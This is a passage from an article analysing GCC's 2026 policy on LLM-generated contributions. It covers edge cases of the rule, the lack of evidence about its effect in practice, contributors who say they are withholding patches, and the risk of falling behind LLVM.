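- **Later repairs.** Suppose an LLM generated a function in March and a developer now rewrites 60 lines of it by hand. Read literally, the new code is "derived from LLM-generated content", and GCC should decline it. That would stop people from maintaining code that GCC has chosen to keep, so the drafters almost certainly didn't intend it.
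- **Older releases.** GCC maintains several versions at once, and developers often copy a fix from the main line of development to an earlier version. If the original fix was generated and went in before July, the copy is a new commit with the same content. A maintainer could treat it as a new contribution or as code that GCC has already accepted.

### Practice since July

Nobody seems to have published an account of GCC refusing a patch under the policy, of a dispute over one, or of how often contributors have used the "Assisted-by:" tag since the announcement. The policy may still have had an effect, because maintainers can decline a patch in an ordinary email that few people outside the project would notice among thousands of others. The July archive of GCC's main discussion list covers only the first few days, when developers were still replying to the announcement.

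A count of tags would also be hard to interpret. It would show how often contributors disclosed generated tests and small changes, which GCC allows, but not how often they hid generated code that GCC bans. A very low count could mean that contributors rarely use LLMs to write code, that they don't know about the tag, or that they leave it out on purpose.

### Withheld patches and the risk of falling behind

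The most direct drawback is the loss of patches that people would otherwise have sent. One Hacker News commenter reported having GCC patches under development and wrote, "now I simply won't submit them". Another comment, possibly by the same person, described work to let programs make Linux system calls (requests to the operating system) through functions built into the compiler. This commenter had lost the original handwritten version in a disk crash and had used AI to restart and extend the work. A planned follow-up would have made GCC check that C programs use a certain kind of data structure correctly.

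These are anonymous reports about patches that nobody else has seen. Another commenter doubted that GCC would have accepted the system call feature, since the standard library already provides such calls. The author replied that it doesn't provide all of them. Nobody has counted the patches GCC has lost, and doing so would be difficult because people who stay away rarely say so.

A Hacker News commenter compared near-total bans to "don't ask don't tell", because good contributors can't discuss the tools they use. GCC's policy is less restrictive, since it lets people talk openly about using LLMs for research and debugging. But a developer who secretly generates code can't ask colleagues which mistakes to look for, and the reviewer doesn't know to look for them.

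Albert said in April that a strict policy could leave GCC behind projects that "take a more pragmatic line". He didn't name any, but LLVM, which accepts generated code, is the obvious candidate. Under GCC's rule, he can still use an LLM to find a bug, study it and test a fix, but he has to write any substantial fix himself.

No published data show GCC losing contributors or falling behind LLVM because of the ban. A reasonable start would be to compare how long each project takes to fix bugs, and how many newcomers return with a second patch, before and after July 2026. Other differences between the projects, such as company funding, could still account for much of the result.
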